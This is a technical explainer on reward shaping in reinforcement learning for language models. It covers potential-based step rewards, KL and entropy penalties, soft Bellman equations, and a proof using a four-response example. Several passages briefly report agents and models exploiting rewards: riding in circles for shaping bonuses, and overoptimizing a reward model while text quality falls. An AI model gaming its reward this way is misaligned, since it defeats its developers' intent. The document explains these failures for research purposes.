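# Do shaped step rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged under KL and entropy regularization?

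## Step rewards, potentials and regularized objectives

A step reward that is a potential difference leaves a language model's optimal policy unchanged, whether the objective is plain reward maximization or includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Fewer changes to the reward are harmless with a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, because multiplying every reward by a positive constant then changes the optimal policy, which it does not do under plain reward maximization. A step reward that is not a potential difference can also change the optimal policy, and a short formula gives the size of the change for each response.

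In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards how to act in a series of situations, called states. Its policy gives the probability of each available action in each state. Developers apply reinforcement learning to language models after the initial training on text. The model writes a response, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. An outcome reward, R(y), is the score for a complete response y. A step reward is a score for a single token (a word or a piece of one) or one step of reasoning, given before the response is complete.

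### Text generation as a decision process

The standard formal model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) model text generation this way in *From r to Q*. The state is the prompt plus all tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. An episode starts at a prompt and stops at a terminal state, after which there is no further reward.

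Two features make this process simpler than most. Its transitions are deterministic, because a sampled token is always appended to the text, so all randomness comes from the model's own sampling. Text also only grows, so each state can be reached in exactly one way, and the states form a tree whose branches are the possible responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and choosing a probability for every token in every state amounts to choosing a distribution over complete responses. Rafailov and colleagues note that training from human feedback typically uses no discount factor. With γ = 1, the return of a response, which training tries to raise, is the sum of its rewards.

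A tree with four possible responses is enough to illustrate every later result numerically. Each response has two tokens, the first A or B and the second C or D. Only AC is correct, so it gets an outcome reward of 1 and the other three get 0.

### Why developers add step rewards

In the four-response tree, a model gets 0 whether it writes A and then D or B and then D, so those two rewards give no evidence that A was the better start. The problem is much worse in a response of several thousand tokens, where a single reward at the end covers every choice. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) notes more generally that an agent rewarded only at the end of a long trajectory may struggle to learn the best policy. For language models, *SHAPE* (2026) attributes inefficient exploration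 and "overthinking" to training on the correctness of the final answer alone.

Step rewards give feedback earlier. In *TACO* (2026), a probe measures whether the model would be correct if it answered at an intermediate point, and the reward for a call to an external tool is the change in that measurement. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean, which can locate the first faulty step in a formal proof.

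A step reward can also teach the wrong behaviour. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a soccer agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) observed a similar problem in an agent learning to ride a bicycle. The agent got a reward for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

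Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle example to a few states. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The rider therefore gains 1 on each round trip and does best by never reaching the goal. A language model that receives a bonus for every reasoning step can likewise accumulate reward without finishing its answer, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delay their end.

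### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the step rewards that avoid this. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and call it a potential. To the reward for moving from state s to state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the added term if and only if it is optimal without it, whatever the function Φ is. In the bicycle example, a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal adds 3 to the reward for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step backward, so the total reward for a round trip is again −2, as it was without the bonus.

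For γ = 1, the usual case for text, the theorem needs two conditions, given in Klassen's slides. The process must be certain to reach a final state that it never leaves and that yields no further reward, and the potential of that state must be zero. A limit on response length ensures the first. The second is easy to overlook, but without it the theorem would allow any amount to be added to any response's reward, because the potential differences along a response sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the prompt. The potential in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) does not meet the second condition. It is a learned score for the quality of the reasoning, set to zero at the prompt, so the total added reward equals the score of the finished response. That score differs between responses, so the theorem does not cover the sum.

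If the potential in the four-response tree is the chance that a random continuation ends correctly, it is 1/4 at the prompt, 1/2 after A and 0 after B. The condition requires it to be 0 once the response is complete.

| Response | Reward for first token | Reward for second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 3/4 |
| AD | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | 0 + 0 − 1/2 = −1/2 | −1/4 |
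| BC | 0 − 1/4 = −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| BD | 0 − 1/4 = −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |

The first token now gets its own reward, positive for A and negative for B. Every total equals the outcome reward minus 1/4, the potential of the prompt, so AC's total still exceeds the others by exactly 1.

Shaping changes the speed of learning. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the best return still obtainable from each state. In the example this is 1 at the prompt and after A, and 0 after B. The shaped reward is then −1 at the token that puts the correct answer out of reach and 0 everywhere else, so the learner only has to look as far as the next token. The ideal potential is unknown before training, but a rough estimate may be enough. Ng and colleagues reported substantial reductions in learning time with potentials built from distances and subgoals, and Adamczyk and colleagues found faster convergence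 with shaped rewards in every maze they tried, with larger savings in larger mazes. Those mazes are small and their rules fully known, so they are weak evidence about how much time shaping would save in training a language model.

The 1999 paper also gives a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than adding potential differences or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant may lead to a worse policy. For text, we can assume a good deal about the environment because the transitions are known in advance.

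Several recent papers on language models cite the theorem but claim little from it. *TACO* presents it as a soundness argument, not a guarantee for the full training procedure, partly because its probe only approximates the value of a state. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* treats the potential form as a model of a good local signal. The 1999 theorem is also limited to policies that maximize expected reward alone.

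### What a KL penalty does to the optimum

The objective in training from human feedback usually has a second term besides reward. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the standard formulation as maximizing reward while keeping the policy close to a reference policy, π_ref. This reference is a fixed model, often the result of an earlier round of training on example responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between the two. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model seldom writes. Training subtracts β times this divergence from the expected reward, where β is a positive weight. The penalty limits how far a flawed reward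 can move the policy from the reference model.

A policy that maximizes expected reward alone is hard-optimal. Murphy cites the classical result that every finite decision process has at least one deterministic hard-optimal policy, which picks a single action in each state. In the example, this policy writes AC every time. A policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL is soft-optimal, and it spreads probability over more than one response.

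The rest of the example shows why. The reference model gives each of the four responses probability 1/4, and we set β = 1/ln 3 ≈ 0.910 so that exp(1/β) = 3, which keeps the later arithmetic in simple fractions. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL | Reward − β·KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always AC | 1 | 1.386 | −0.262 |
| Reference model, unchanged | 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 |
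| AC 1/2, the others 1/6 each | 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.369 |

A policy that always writes AC gets the full reward, but its penalty is larger than the reward, so it scores worse than no training. The third policy is the soft optimum, which the next section derives from the objective. A smaller β would move the optimum closer to AC alone and a larger β would move it closer to the reference model, but no positive β makes it deterministic. If a policy that writes only AC shifts a small probability ε to the other responses, its expected reward falls by ε, but its penalty falls by roughly β·ε·ln(1/ε), which is larger than ε when ε is small enough. The optimum therefore keeps some probability on every response that the reference model can write.

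The entropy bonus works in much the same way, but without a reference model. Training adds β times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Because the reference model in the example is uniform, any policy's entropy equals ln 4 minus its KL divergence from that model. The KL and entropy objectives therefore differ only by a constant and have the same optimum.

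"Unchanged" means different things for hard-optimal and soft-optimal policies, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines both. Two rewards have the same hard-optimal policies if the same actions are best in every state. They have the same soft-optimal policy if every action in every state has the same soft advantage under both rewards. An action's soft advantage is its value minus the soft value of the state, which is the best regularized return obtainable from there. The soft-optimal policy therefore changes if the gap between any two actions changes, even if both are bad and the best actions stay the same.

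In the example, the hard-optimal policy can choose either C or D after B, since both earn 0 and it never writes B. The soft-optimal policy must assign probability 2/3 to A, 3/4 to C after A, and 1/2 to C after B.

Adding potential differences to the step rewards meets the stricter criterion. Gleave and Toyer prove this for an entropy bonus, and Adamczyk and colleagues prove it for a KL penalty to any reference policy that gives every action a positive probability. It holds because a potential shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. Multiplying the rewards by a constant does not meet the criterion. If the grader awards 2 for AC instead of 1, the hard-optimal policy still writes AC every time, but the soft-optimal probability of AC rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and that of each of the others falls from 1/6 to 1/12.

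## Writing down the objective a training run optimizes

The probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 are optimal under a KL penalty to a fixed reference model. This penalty is one kind of regularizer, a term that a training run adds to the reward to restrain the policy. Developers also use other regularizers, or none, so we have to know a run's optimum before we can check whether a step reward preserves it. The optimum depends on the regularizer, its weight, and the policy from which the run measures distance.

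The table gives the result of five choices for the four-response tree, with the uniform reference model and β = 1/ln 3.

| Regularizer | Where training ends | AC | AD | BC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL to a fixed reference model | π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β), normalized | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Entropy of the whole response | exp(R(y)/β), normalized | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| KL to the previous policy | the starting model, restricted to its best responses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
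| Entropy of the current token only | at each token, exp(expected reward/β), normalized | 0.521 | 0.174 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| None | any mixture of the best responses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### A KL penalty to a fixed reference model

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on a reward model learned from human preferences typically includes a KL penalty. The reward model's score usually comes at the end of the response, while the penalty accumulates token by token.

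We can find the optimum by working backwards from the last token. Take one state and suppose that Q(a), the best regularized return after action a, is already known. A policy π then scores

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − β Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)).

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β) over all actions, and let p(a) = π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β)/Z, which is a probability distribution. Solving the definition of p for Q(a) and substituting the result turns the score into

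β log Z − β KL(π‖p).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals p. The best policy is therefore p, and its score is β log Z. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the same identity for whole responses.

Applying this to every state gives the soft Bellman equations. They are the regularized version of the equations Bellman introduced for ordinary decision processes, where a state's value is the largest value among its actions.

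Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV*(s′)

V*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q*(s, a)/β)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β)

Here s′ is the text after appending token a, and a complete response has V* = 0. As β shrinks, V*(s) approaches the ordinary maximum of Q*, and as β grows, it approaches the average of Q* under the reference model. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, prove for language models that the equations have a unique solution and that the resulting policy is the only optimal one. They place an outcome reward on the last token. Adamczyk and colleagues use the same equations, but their β is the inverse of the one here.

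In the example, exp(1/β) = 3 and only C after A earns a reward, so the soft values are:

V*(A) = β ln(1/2 · 3 + 1/2 · 1) = β ln 2 = 0.631

V*(B) = β ln(1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1) = 0

V*(prompt) = β ln(1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 1) = β ln 1.5 = 0.369

The 2 in the last line is exp(V*(A)/β). The third equation gives the policy: π*(A) = (1/2 · 2)/1.5 = 2/3 and π*(C after A) = (1/2 · 3)/2 = 3/4, so AC has probability 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/2. The soft value after A is below 1 because the penalty increases as the policy becomes more certain. Always writing C would earn the full reward but incur a penalty of β ln 2, leaving 0.369, whereas writing C three times out of four leaves 0.631.

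For text there is also a formula for complete responses. Multiply the token probabilities along a response y, using the third equation for each. Every token contributes π_ref(a|s) and an exponential of its reward plus the next soft value minus the current one. With γ = 1, each soft value between the prompt and the end occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. What remains is

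p*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z, with Z = exp(V*(prompt)/β),

where R(y) now stands for the sum of all rewards along the response, step rewards included. In the example Z = 1/4 · (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, as before.

The formula requires both γ = 1 and deterministic transitions. With γ = 1/2 the soft values no longer cancel, and the optimum becomes 0.439 for AC, 0.146 for AD and 0.207 each for BC and BD. AD and BC then have different probabilities, although they earn the same reward and the reference model writes them equally often. Clavier and colleagues note that γ = 1 is safe for text because a response has a maximum length. Transitions are not deterministic when a model calls an external tool whose output varies between calls. The formula would then raise the probability of lucky tool outputs, which the policy cannot control.

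The weight β need not be constant either. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models set a target KL divergence and used a controller to adjust β by at most 2% per update to meet it. The open-instruct training code now uses a constant 0.05. This choice affects which reward changes preserve the optimal policy. Doubling every reward changes the soft optimum if β is constant, but a controller that reaches its target would also double β and keep the optimum the same.

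### The penalty as an entropy bonus plus a reward

The logarithm of π/π_ref is log π − log π_ref, so the KL penalty splits into two parts:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β · entropy(π) + the average of β log π_ref(y) over responses from π.

A KL penalty is therefore equivalent to an entropy bonus on the whole response plus an extra reward of β log π_ref for each token. Rafailov and colleagues write the usual RLHF objective this way. Without the extra reward, the optimal policy is exp(R(y)/β), normalized over all responses.

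The two optima coincide in the table only because the reference model is uniform and all responses have the same length. If the reference model instead writes A with probability 1/4 and still chooses evenly between C and D, AC and AD each have probability 1/8, and BC and BD each have 3/8. Multiplying AC's probability by 3 and normalizing gives a KL optimum of 0.3 for AC, 0.1 for AD, and 0.3 each for BC and BD. The entropy optimum remains 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 because it doesn't depend on the reference model.

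The change comes from the extra reward, which is β ln(1/4) = −1.262 for A and β ln(3/4) = −0.262 for B. B therefore gets exactly 1 more than A, which cancels the grader's reward for the correct answer and leaves AC tied with two wrong responses.

Adamczyk and colleagues prove a lemma for replacing one reference model with another. In the notation used here, a run with reward r and reference π₀ has the same soft-optimal policy and the same soft values as a run with reference π₁ and reward

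r(s, a) + β log(π₀(a|s)/π₁(a|s)),

provided that π₁ gives every action a positive probability. The added reward exactly offsets the change in the penalty, so every policy has the same score in both runs. To move the example from the uniform reference to the one that seldom writes A, add β ln 2 = 0.631 to the reward for A and β ln(2/3) = −0.369 to the reward for B. The optimum returns to 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Changing the reference without this correction has the same effect on the optimum as changing the reward.

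A run can also have both a KL penalty with weight β and an entropy bonus with weight α. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) raised to the power β/(α + β), times exp(R(y)/(α + β)). The bonus therefore reduces the reference model's influence and raises the effective β to α + β. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, recommend tuning the two weights independently. On three simulated robots, this gave mean total rewards of 5,488, 4,401 and 5,568, compared with 5,419, 3,864 and 4,019 for an ordinary KL penalty. The first gain is about 1%, and the results for the other two robots varied widely between runs.

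### Training with an entropy bonus alone

The entropy optimum gives fluent and meaningless text the same weight if both earn the same reward. This is harmless in the example, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many texts of 101 tokens as of 100. With rewards between 0 and 1, a single correct answer can match the combined weight of all 100-token strings only if β is about 0.0009 or less. If responses could have any length, the weights would add up to infinity and no optimum would exist. With a KL penalty, the sum stays finite because the reference model's probabilities add up to 1.

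Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in practice. They trained two open Pythia models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, to write summaries that a reward model scores highly. GPT-4o-mini compared the results with reference summaries. Their bonus divides β by the response length, which makes it much weaker than a bonus on the entropy of the whole response and gives it a different optimum when responses differ in length.

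At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where KL-penalized training works well, the smaller model overoptimized with every entropy weight, meaning that it exploited the reward model and its scores rose while the quality of its text fell. Training was more stable at 10⁻⁷, but even a run with no entropy bonus won about 50% of comparisons. That is close to the 50–55% of well-behaved KL runs and well above the 30–35% of the model before reinforcement learning, so the low learning rate explains the good result more than the bonus does.

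The larger model did worse, and no entropy run beat the model it started from, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Çağatan and Akgün also tightened the algorithm's limit on the size of each update from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁴, but the model still overoptimized. Distance from the reference model grew almost linearly in the entropy runs, while with a well-tuned KL penalty it grew very slowly after the early gains. The entropy bonus rose in the runs that failed, which gave the policy extra reward as it drifted, and decayed in the stable ones.

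These experiments used small models and one summarization dataset, but the failure fits the formula, which has no term to keep the policy near fluent text. Çağatan and Akgün also tried penalizing entropy instead of rewarding it. With a coefficient of 10⁻⁶, the penalty prevented overoptimization in the smaller model, but in the larger model it either stalled learning or failed to stop overoptimization.

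### A KL penalty to the previous policy

Some methods measure the KL divergence from the latest policy and move the reference along as training proceeds. This is a form of mirror descent, an optimization method in which each step trades improvement against distance from the current point. If each step finds the exact optimum over responses, the closed form applies with the current policy π_k as the reference:

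π_{k+1}(y) is proportional to π_k(y) exp(R(y)/β).

In the example, the probability of AC rises from 1/4 to 1/2, 3/4 and 9/10 in the first three steps. After K steps the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(K·R(y)/β), which is the optimum for a fixed reference with β/K in place of β. As K grows, the policy converges to one that produces only the highest-reward responses, in the same proportions as in the starting model. Doubling the rewards speeds up convergence without changing the limit.

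*Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) gives a token-level version that multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of its advantage, which is the change in the current policy's expected reward once that token is written. With 1/β as the step size, the first update gives AC a probability of 0.475 instead of 1/2, because the advantage of A is computed under the current policy, which writes D next half the time.

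Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, argue that moving the reference also makes the optimum easier to reach. They construct a problem in which the base model writes a best response with probability at least 1/6. Gradient ascent on the expected reward first makes that response exponentially rare, even though the average reward rises throughout. Coming within ε of the maximum reward then takes a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/√ε.

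A KL penalty to the base model does not prevent this, because the penalty must be weak to allow a policy within ε of the maximum, and a weak penalty also lets the best response become rare. Strong regularization with frequent resets avoids the problem, because each step stays local and the steps add up. Huang and colleagues prove that this works for policies that adjust only a linear layer on top of fixed pretrained features, so the guarantee does not extend to full language models. Their proof of the failure covers the even simpler case of a single prompt with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response. They expect the failure to persist in practice but do not prove it.

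A paper can make it hard to tell which reference model a run used. Dymetman describes DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with the algorithm GRPO, as optimizing reward minus a KL penalty to the base model. Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's training as an example of GRPO with reference resets. If the base model stays the reference, the optimal policy keeps some probability on wrong answers, whereas repeated resets can remove it. Determining which description applies requires the training code or a detailed report.

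Some algorithms keep the policy near its predecessor without an explicit penalty. According to Huang and colleagues, the Kimi models of 2025 used a squared loss that fits the log ratio of the new and old policies' probabilities to the reward minus a baseline. With the right baseline, this loss is zero exactly at the mirror-descent update, so the method implicitly resets its reference policy.

### An entropy bonus on the current token only

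Many implementations of PPO, a training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, use a different entropy bonus from the one above. Wang and colleagues compare the two. If the entropy is part of the return, the credit for a token includes the entropy of all later tokens. In the common PPO implementation, the credit for a token includes only later rewards, and the update adds the gradient of the entropy at the current token. The model therefore learns to keep the entropy of its current choice high but gets no credit for reaching states where later choices have high entropy.

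The updates converge to a policy in which each token's probability is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the policy's own expected reward after that token. In the example, C after A has probability 3/4, as before. The expected reward after A is then 3/4, which is higher than the soft value of 0.631 because it leaves out the penalty. Since exp(0.75/β) = 2.280, A has probability 2.280/3.280 = 0.695, and the responses AC, AD, BC and BD have probabilities 0.521, 0.174, 0.152 and 0.152. AD is more likely than BC although both have zero reward, so the closed form for responses does not hold. A potential still cancels in every state, as it does under a KL penalty.

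Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots with the full bonus and with the current-step version. On a running cheetah, the full bonus gave a mean return of 4,994, against 3,291 for the current-step version. On another robot, the two did about equally well. The runs used different entropy weights, and the authors say that more tuning could improve the current-step version.

### No regularizer

With a weight of zero, any policy that writes only the highest-scoring responses is optimal. The four-response tree has only one such response, AC. If BC were also correct, a policy that always writes AC, one that always writes BC, and every mixture of the two would earn exactly 1. Dymetman points out that such ties are normal with graders that mark answers right or wrong. The objective then scores a policy that keeps the base model's variety no higher than one that repeats a single correct answer.

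With a very small β, the soft optimum is unique, and it approaches the base model restricted to its correct responses as β approaches zero. At β = 0, that policy is only one of many optimal policies. Even with the penalty, a network that cannot represent the exact optimum may end up far from it.

Dymetman illustrates this with five responses, three of them correct. The base model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct responses close to the base model's proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the same response 88% of the time. Based on these numbers, the second policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064. A low β can therefore reduce variety, even though the exact optimum would preserve it.

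Setting the KL coefficient β to zero is now common for reasoning models and models that use tools. Lambert reports that GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement" and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0. In a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, also at β = 0, the reward rose over about a million episodes, while the KL divergence rose at first and then fluctuated. Lambert considers this pattern healthy. He thinks β = 0 has become common because graders that verify answers are much harder to exploit than learned reward models, which makes a penalty against exploitation less important.

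*CARE-RFT* (2026) finds that training without the KL penalty gives larger gains on the mathematics benchmark MATH, but that the penalty preserves factual accuracy and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The paper attributes the smaller gains to the penalty having no upper bound. A token that the reference model almost never writes can incur a penalty larger than any reward, even if it starts a useful new line of reasoning.

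In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a run without a KL penalty crashed. The probabilities computed during training diverged from those computed during generation, and the reward collapsed. With the penalty, training remained stable. Lambert calls this mismatch the main problem in long tool-using episodes, but the recipes he cites handle it without a KL penalty.

Without a regularizer, how much entropy the policy keeps depends on the training algorithm. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that entropy collapses under GRPO, while two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, preserve it implicitly. The numerical precision of the training software also affects how much entropy remains.

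Recent recipes also limit how far the model being trained may drift from the version that generated its responses. The methods Lambert gives as examples, including those of GLM-5 and Kimi, discard the gradient for tokens on which the two versions differ too much. This restricts individual updates but adds no term to the reward, so the stated objective is still expected reward alone.

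## Proving that shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged

Some papers on language models cite the 1999 theorem for regularized runs. For example, *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines its objective as reward minus a KL penalty and cites the theorem as the guarantee that potential differences leave the optimal policy unchanged. The conclusion is correct, but the theorem covers only runs without a regularizer, so the regularized case needs its own proof.

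### The theorem and its proof

Take a run with reward r, reference model π_ref, weight β and discount factor γ. Let Φ be any function of the state that is zero for complete responses, and replace the reward with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state after token a. Mark the quantities of the shaped run with a prime. Then, for every state and token,

Q′*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

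V′*(s) = V*(s) − Φ(s)

π′*(a|s) = π*(a|s)

The proof works backwards from the last token, as the soft Bellman equations do. For a complete response, both soft values are 0 and so is Φ, so the equation for V′* holds there. Now take any other state s, and suppose that this equation holds for every state one token further on. The soft Bellman equation for the shaped run gives

Q′*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV′*(s′)

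= r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV*(s′) − γΦ(s′)

= r(s, a) + γV*(s′) − Φ(s)

= Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The potential of the next state raises the immediate reward by γΦ(s′) and lowers the discounted future value by the same amount. Only Φ(s) remains, and it is the same for every token the model could write in state s. It therefore factors out of the sum that defines the soft value:

V′*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp((Q*(s, a) − Φ(s))/β)

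= β log [exp(−Φ(s)/β) · Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q*(s, a)/β)]

= V*(s) − Φ(s).

The equation for V′* therefore holds at s too, and repeating the argument shows that it holds at every earlier state back to the prompt. Since Q* and V* fall by the same amount, their difference, the soft advantage, does not change. The optimal policy is π_ref(a|s) exp((Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/β), which depends on Q* and V* only through the soft advantage, so it does not change.

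This argument must start from a last token, and a limit on response length guarantees there is one. For processes that may never end, Gleave and Toyer use a discount factor below 1 and show that Q′* + Φ satisfies the soft Bellman equations of the original reward. Those equations have only one solution, so Q′* + Φ equals Q*. Their theorem sets β = 1.

Adamczyk and colleagues prove the version with a KL penalty differently. They start from a task with the reward Φ(s) − γΦ(s′). Every action in state s has the value Φ(s), so the soft value is Φ and the optimal policy is the reference model. Another of their theorems allows a solved task's reward to be subtracted from a new task's without changing the new task's optimal policy, provided that the solved task's optimal policy becomes the reference. Here that policy is already the reference, so the reference stays the same, and the subtraction adds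 the potential difference γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the new task's reward.

Shaping results for entropy-regularized reinforcement learning appeared before 2022, although Adamczyk and colleagues wrote that year that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet derived any. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, reported that potential-based shaping does not affect soft Q-learning's ability to find the optimal policy. Soft Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates Q* with an entropy bonus. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stated the result for a class of regularizers.

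Unlike the closed form for complete responses in the previous section, the shaping theorem does not require γ = 1 or deterministic transitions. If a tool returns different outputs on different calls, the potential of the next state cancels separately for each possible output. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, prove a variant that replaces the potential of the observed next state with its expected value. They estimate the expectation with a learned model of the environment, so errors in that model enter the reward. Shaping with the observed next state avoids these errors because it needs no model.

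Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the effect of shaping on suboptimal policies also matters. Adamczyk and colleagues show that shaping lowers the soft value of every policy by Φ(s), including the optimal one. The gap between a policy's value and the optimum is therefore the same under both rewards, and a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is equally close to optimal for the original. In the four-response tree, the untrained reference model scores 0.250 and the optimum 0.369. Shaping with the potential used earlier, which is 1/4 at the prompt, lowers these scores to 0 and 0.119, so the gap remains 0.119.

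### A potential for the state after A

Set Φ(A) = 0.631, the soft value of the state after A, and make all other potentials zero.

| Response | Reward for first token | Reward for second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.631 | 1 − 0.631 = 0.369 | 1 |
| AD | 0.631 | 0 − 0.631 = −0.631 | 0 |
| BC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The run pays 0.631 for writing A and takes it back at the next token, whether that is C or D. Because 0.631 is β ln 2, the exponentials are simple: exp(0.631/β) = 2, exp(0.369/β) = 3/2 and exp(−0.631/β) = 1/2. The soft values of the shaped run are:

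V′*(A) = β ln(1/2 · 3/2 + 1/2 · 1/2) = β ln 1 = 0

V′*(B) = 0

V′*(prompt) = β ln(1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 1) = β ln 1.5 = 0.369

Shaping lowers the value after A by exactly Φ(A) and leaves the value of the prompt unchanged, because the prompt's potential is zero. The probability of A is (1/2 · 2)/1.5 = 2/3, and that of C after A is (1/2 · 3/2)/1 = 3/4. Both are the same as without shaping, so AC still has probability 1/2.

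The shaped run is easier to solve, though, because the soft value is now zero after either first token, so each token's reward is enough to determine its optimal probability. This potential is the soft counterpart of the ideal potential in Klassen's slides, with V* in place of the best unregularized return.

### Which regularizers the proof covers

The KL penalty enters the proof only where the sum over tokens defines the soft value. For a general regularizer, that sum becomes

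V*(s) = max over p of [Σ_a p(a) Q*(s, a) − Ω_s(p)],

where p is a distribution over the next token and Ω_s(p) is the penalty on it in state s. Subtract Φ(s) from every Q*(s, a). Since the probabilities in p add up to 1, the expression in brackets falls by Φ(s) for every p. The maximum falls by Φ(s) too, and the same p attains it. This step relies on two properties of the penalty: it depends only on the policy's distribution in state s, and it does not depend on the reward.

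Jeon and colleagues state the result for every strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards enough that a single p is best. According to the summary in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025), the general Bellman equations for such a penalty also have a unique solution when γ is below 1, so Gleave and Toyer's argument still applies. The penalty can differ between states, as in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023). A run could use a larger β for the first hundred tokens than for the rest, or change the reference model halfway through a response, and shaping would still leave the soft-optimal policy unchanged.

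One penalty of this kind comes from the Tsallis entropy, which Jeon and colleagues use in their experiments. In its simplest form, the bonus is β times the probability that two independent draws of the next token differ. With two tokens whose values differ by g, the better one has optimal probability 1/2 + g/(4β), capped at 1. In the tree, this gives AC probability 0.523, AD 0.152, and BC and BD 0.162 each. When β is 0.5 or less, the cap applies and D after A gets probability zero, unlike under a KL penalty. The formula depends on the token values only through g, and shaping does not change the gap between tokens in the same state.

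Shaping can change the optimal policy when the penalty depends on the reward. Suppose a run sets β in proportion to the spread of its step rewards. In the tree, the original step rewards are all 0 except for a single 1, while the shaped ones range from −0.631 to 0.631. Shaping would therefore generally change β, and so the optimum, even though the total rewards stay the same.

For a KL penalty to the previous policy, the theorem applies to each update separately, with the current policy π_k as the reference. If the shaped and unshaped runs start from the same model, they have the same π_1, so they use the same reference for the next update and reach the same π_2, and so on. In the example, the probability of AC therefore rises by the same amount at each update with or without the potential on A. The token-level version, which uses the advantage under the current policy, is also unchanged,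 because shaping lowers that policy's expected reward after each token in a state s by the same Φ(s).

The entropy bonus on the current token needs a separate check because the resulting policy does not maximize a single overall objective. Shaping multiplies the weight exp(Q/β) of every token in a state by the same factor, exp(−Φ(s)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. With Φ(A) = 0.631, the expected reward after A is 3/4 − 0.631 = 0.119. Adding the 0.631 for A itself gives 0.75, the same as without shaping, so A keeps its probability of 0.695.

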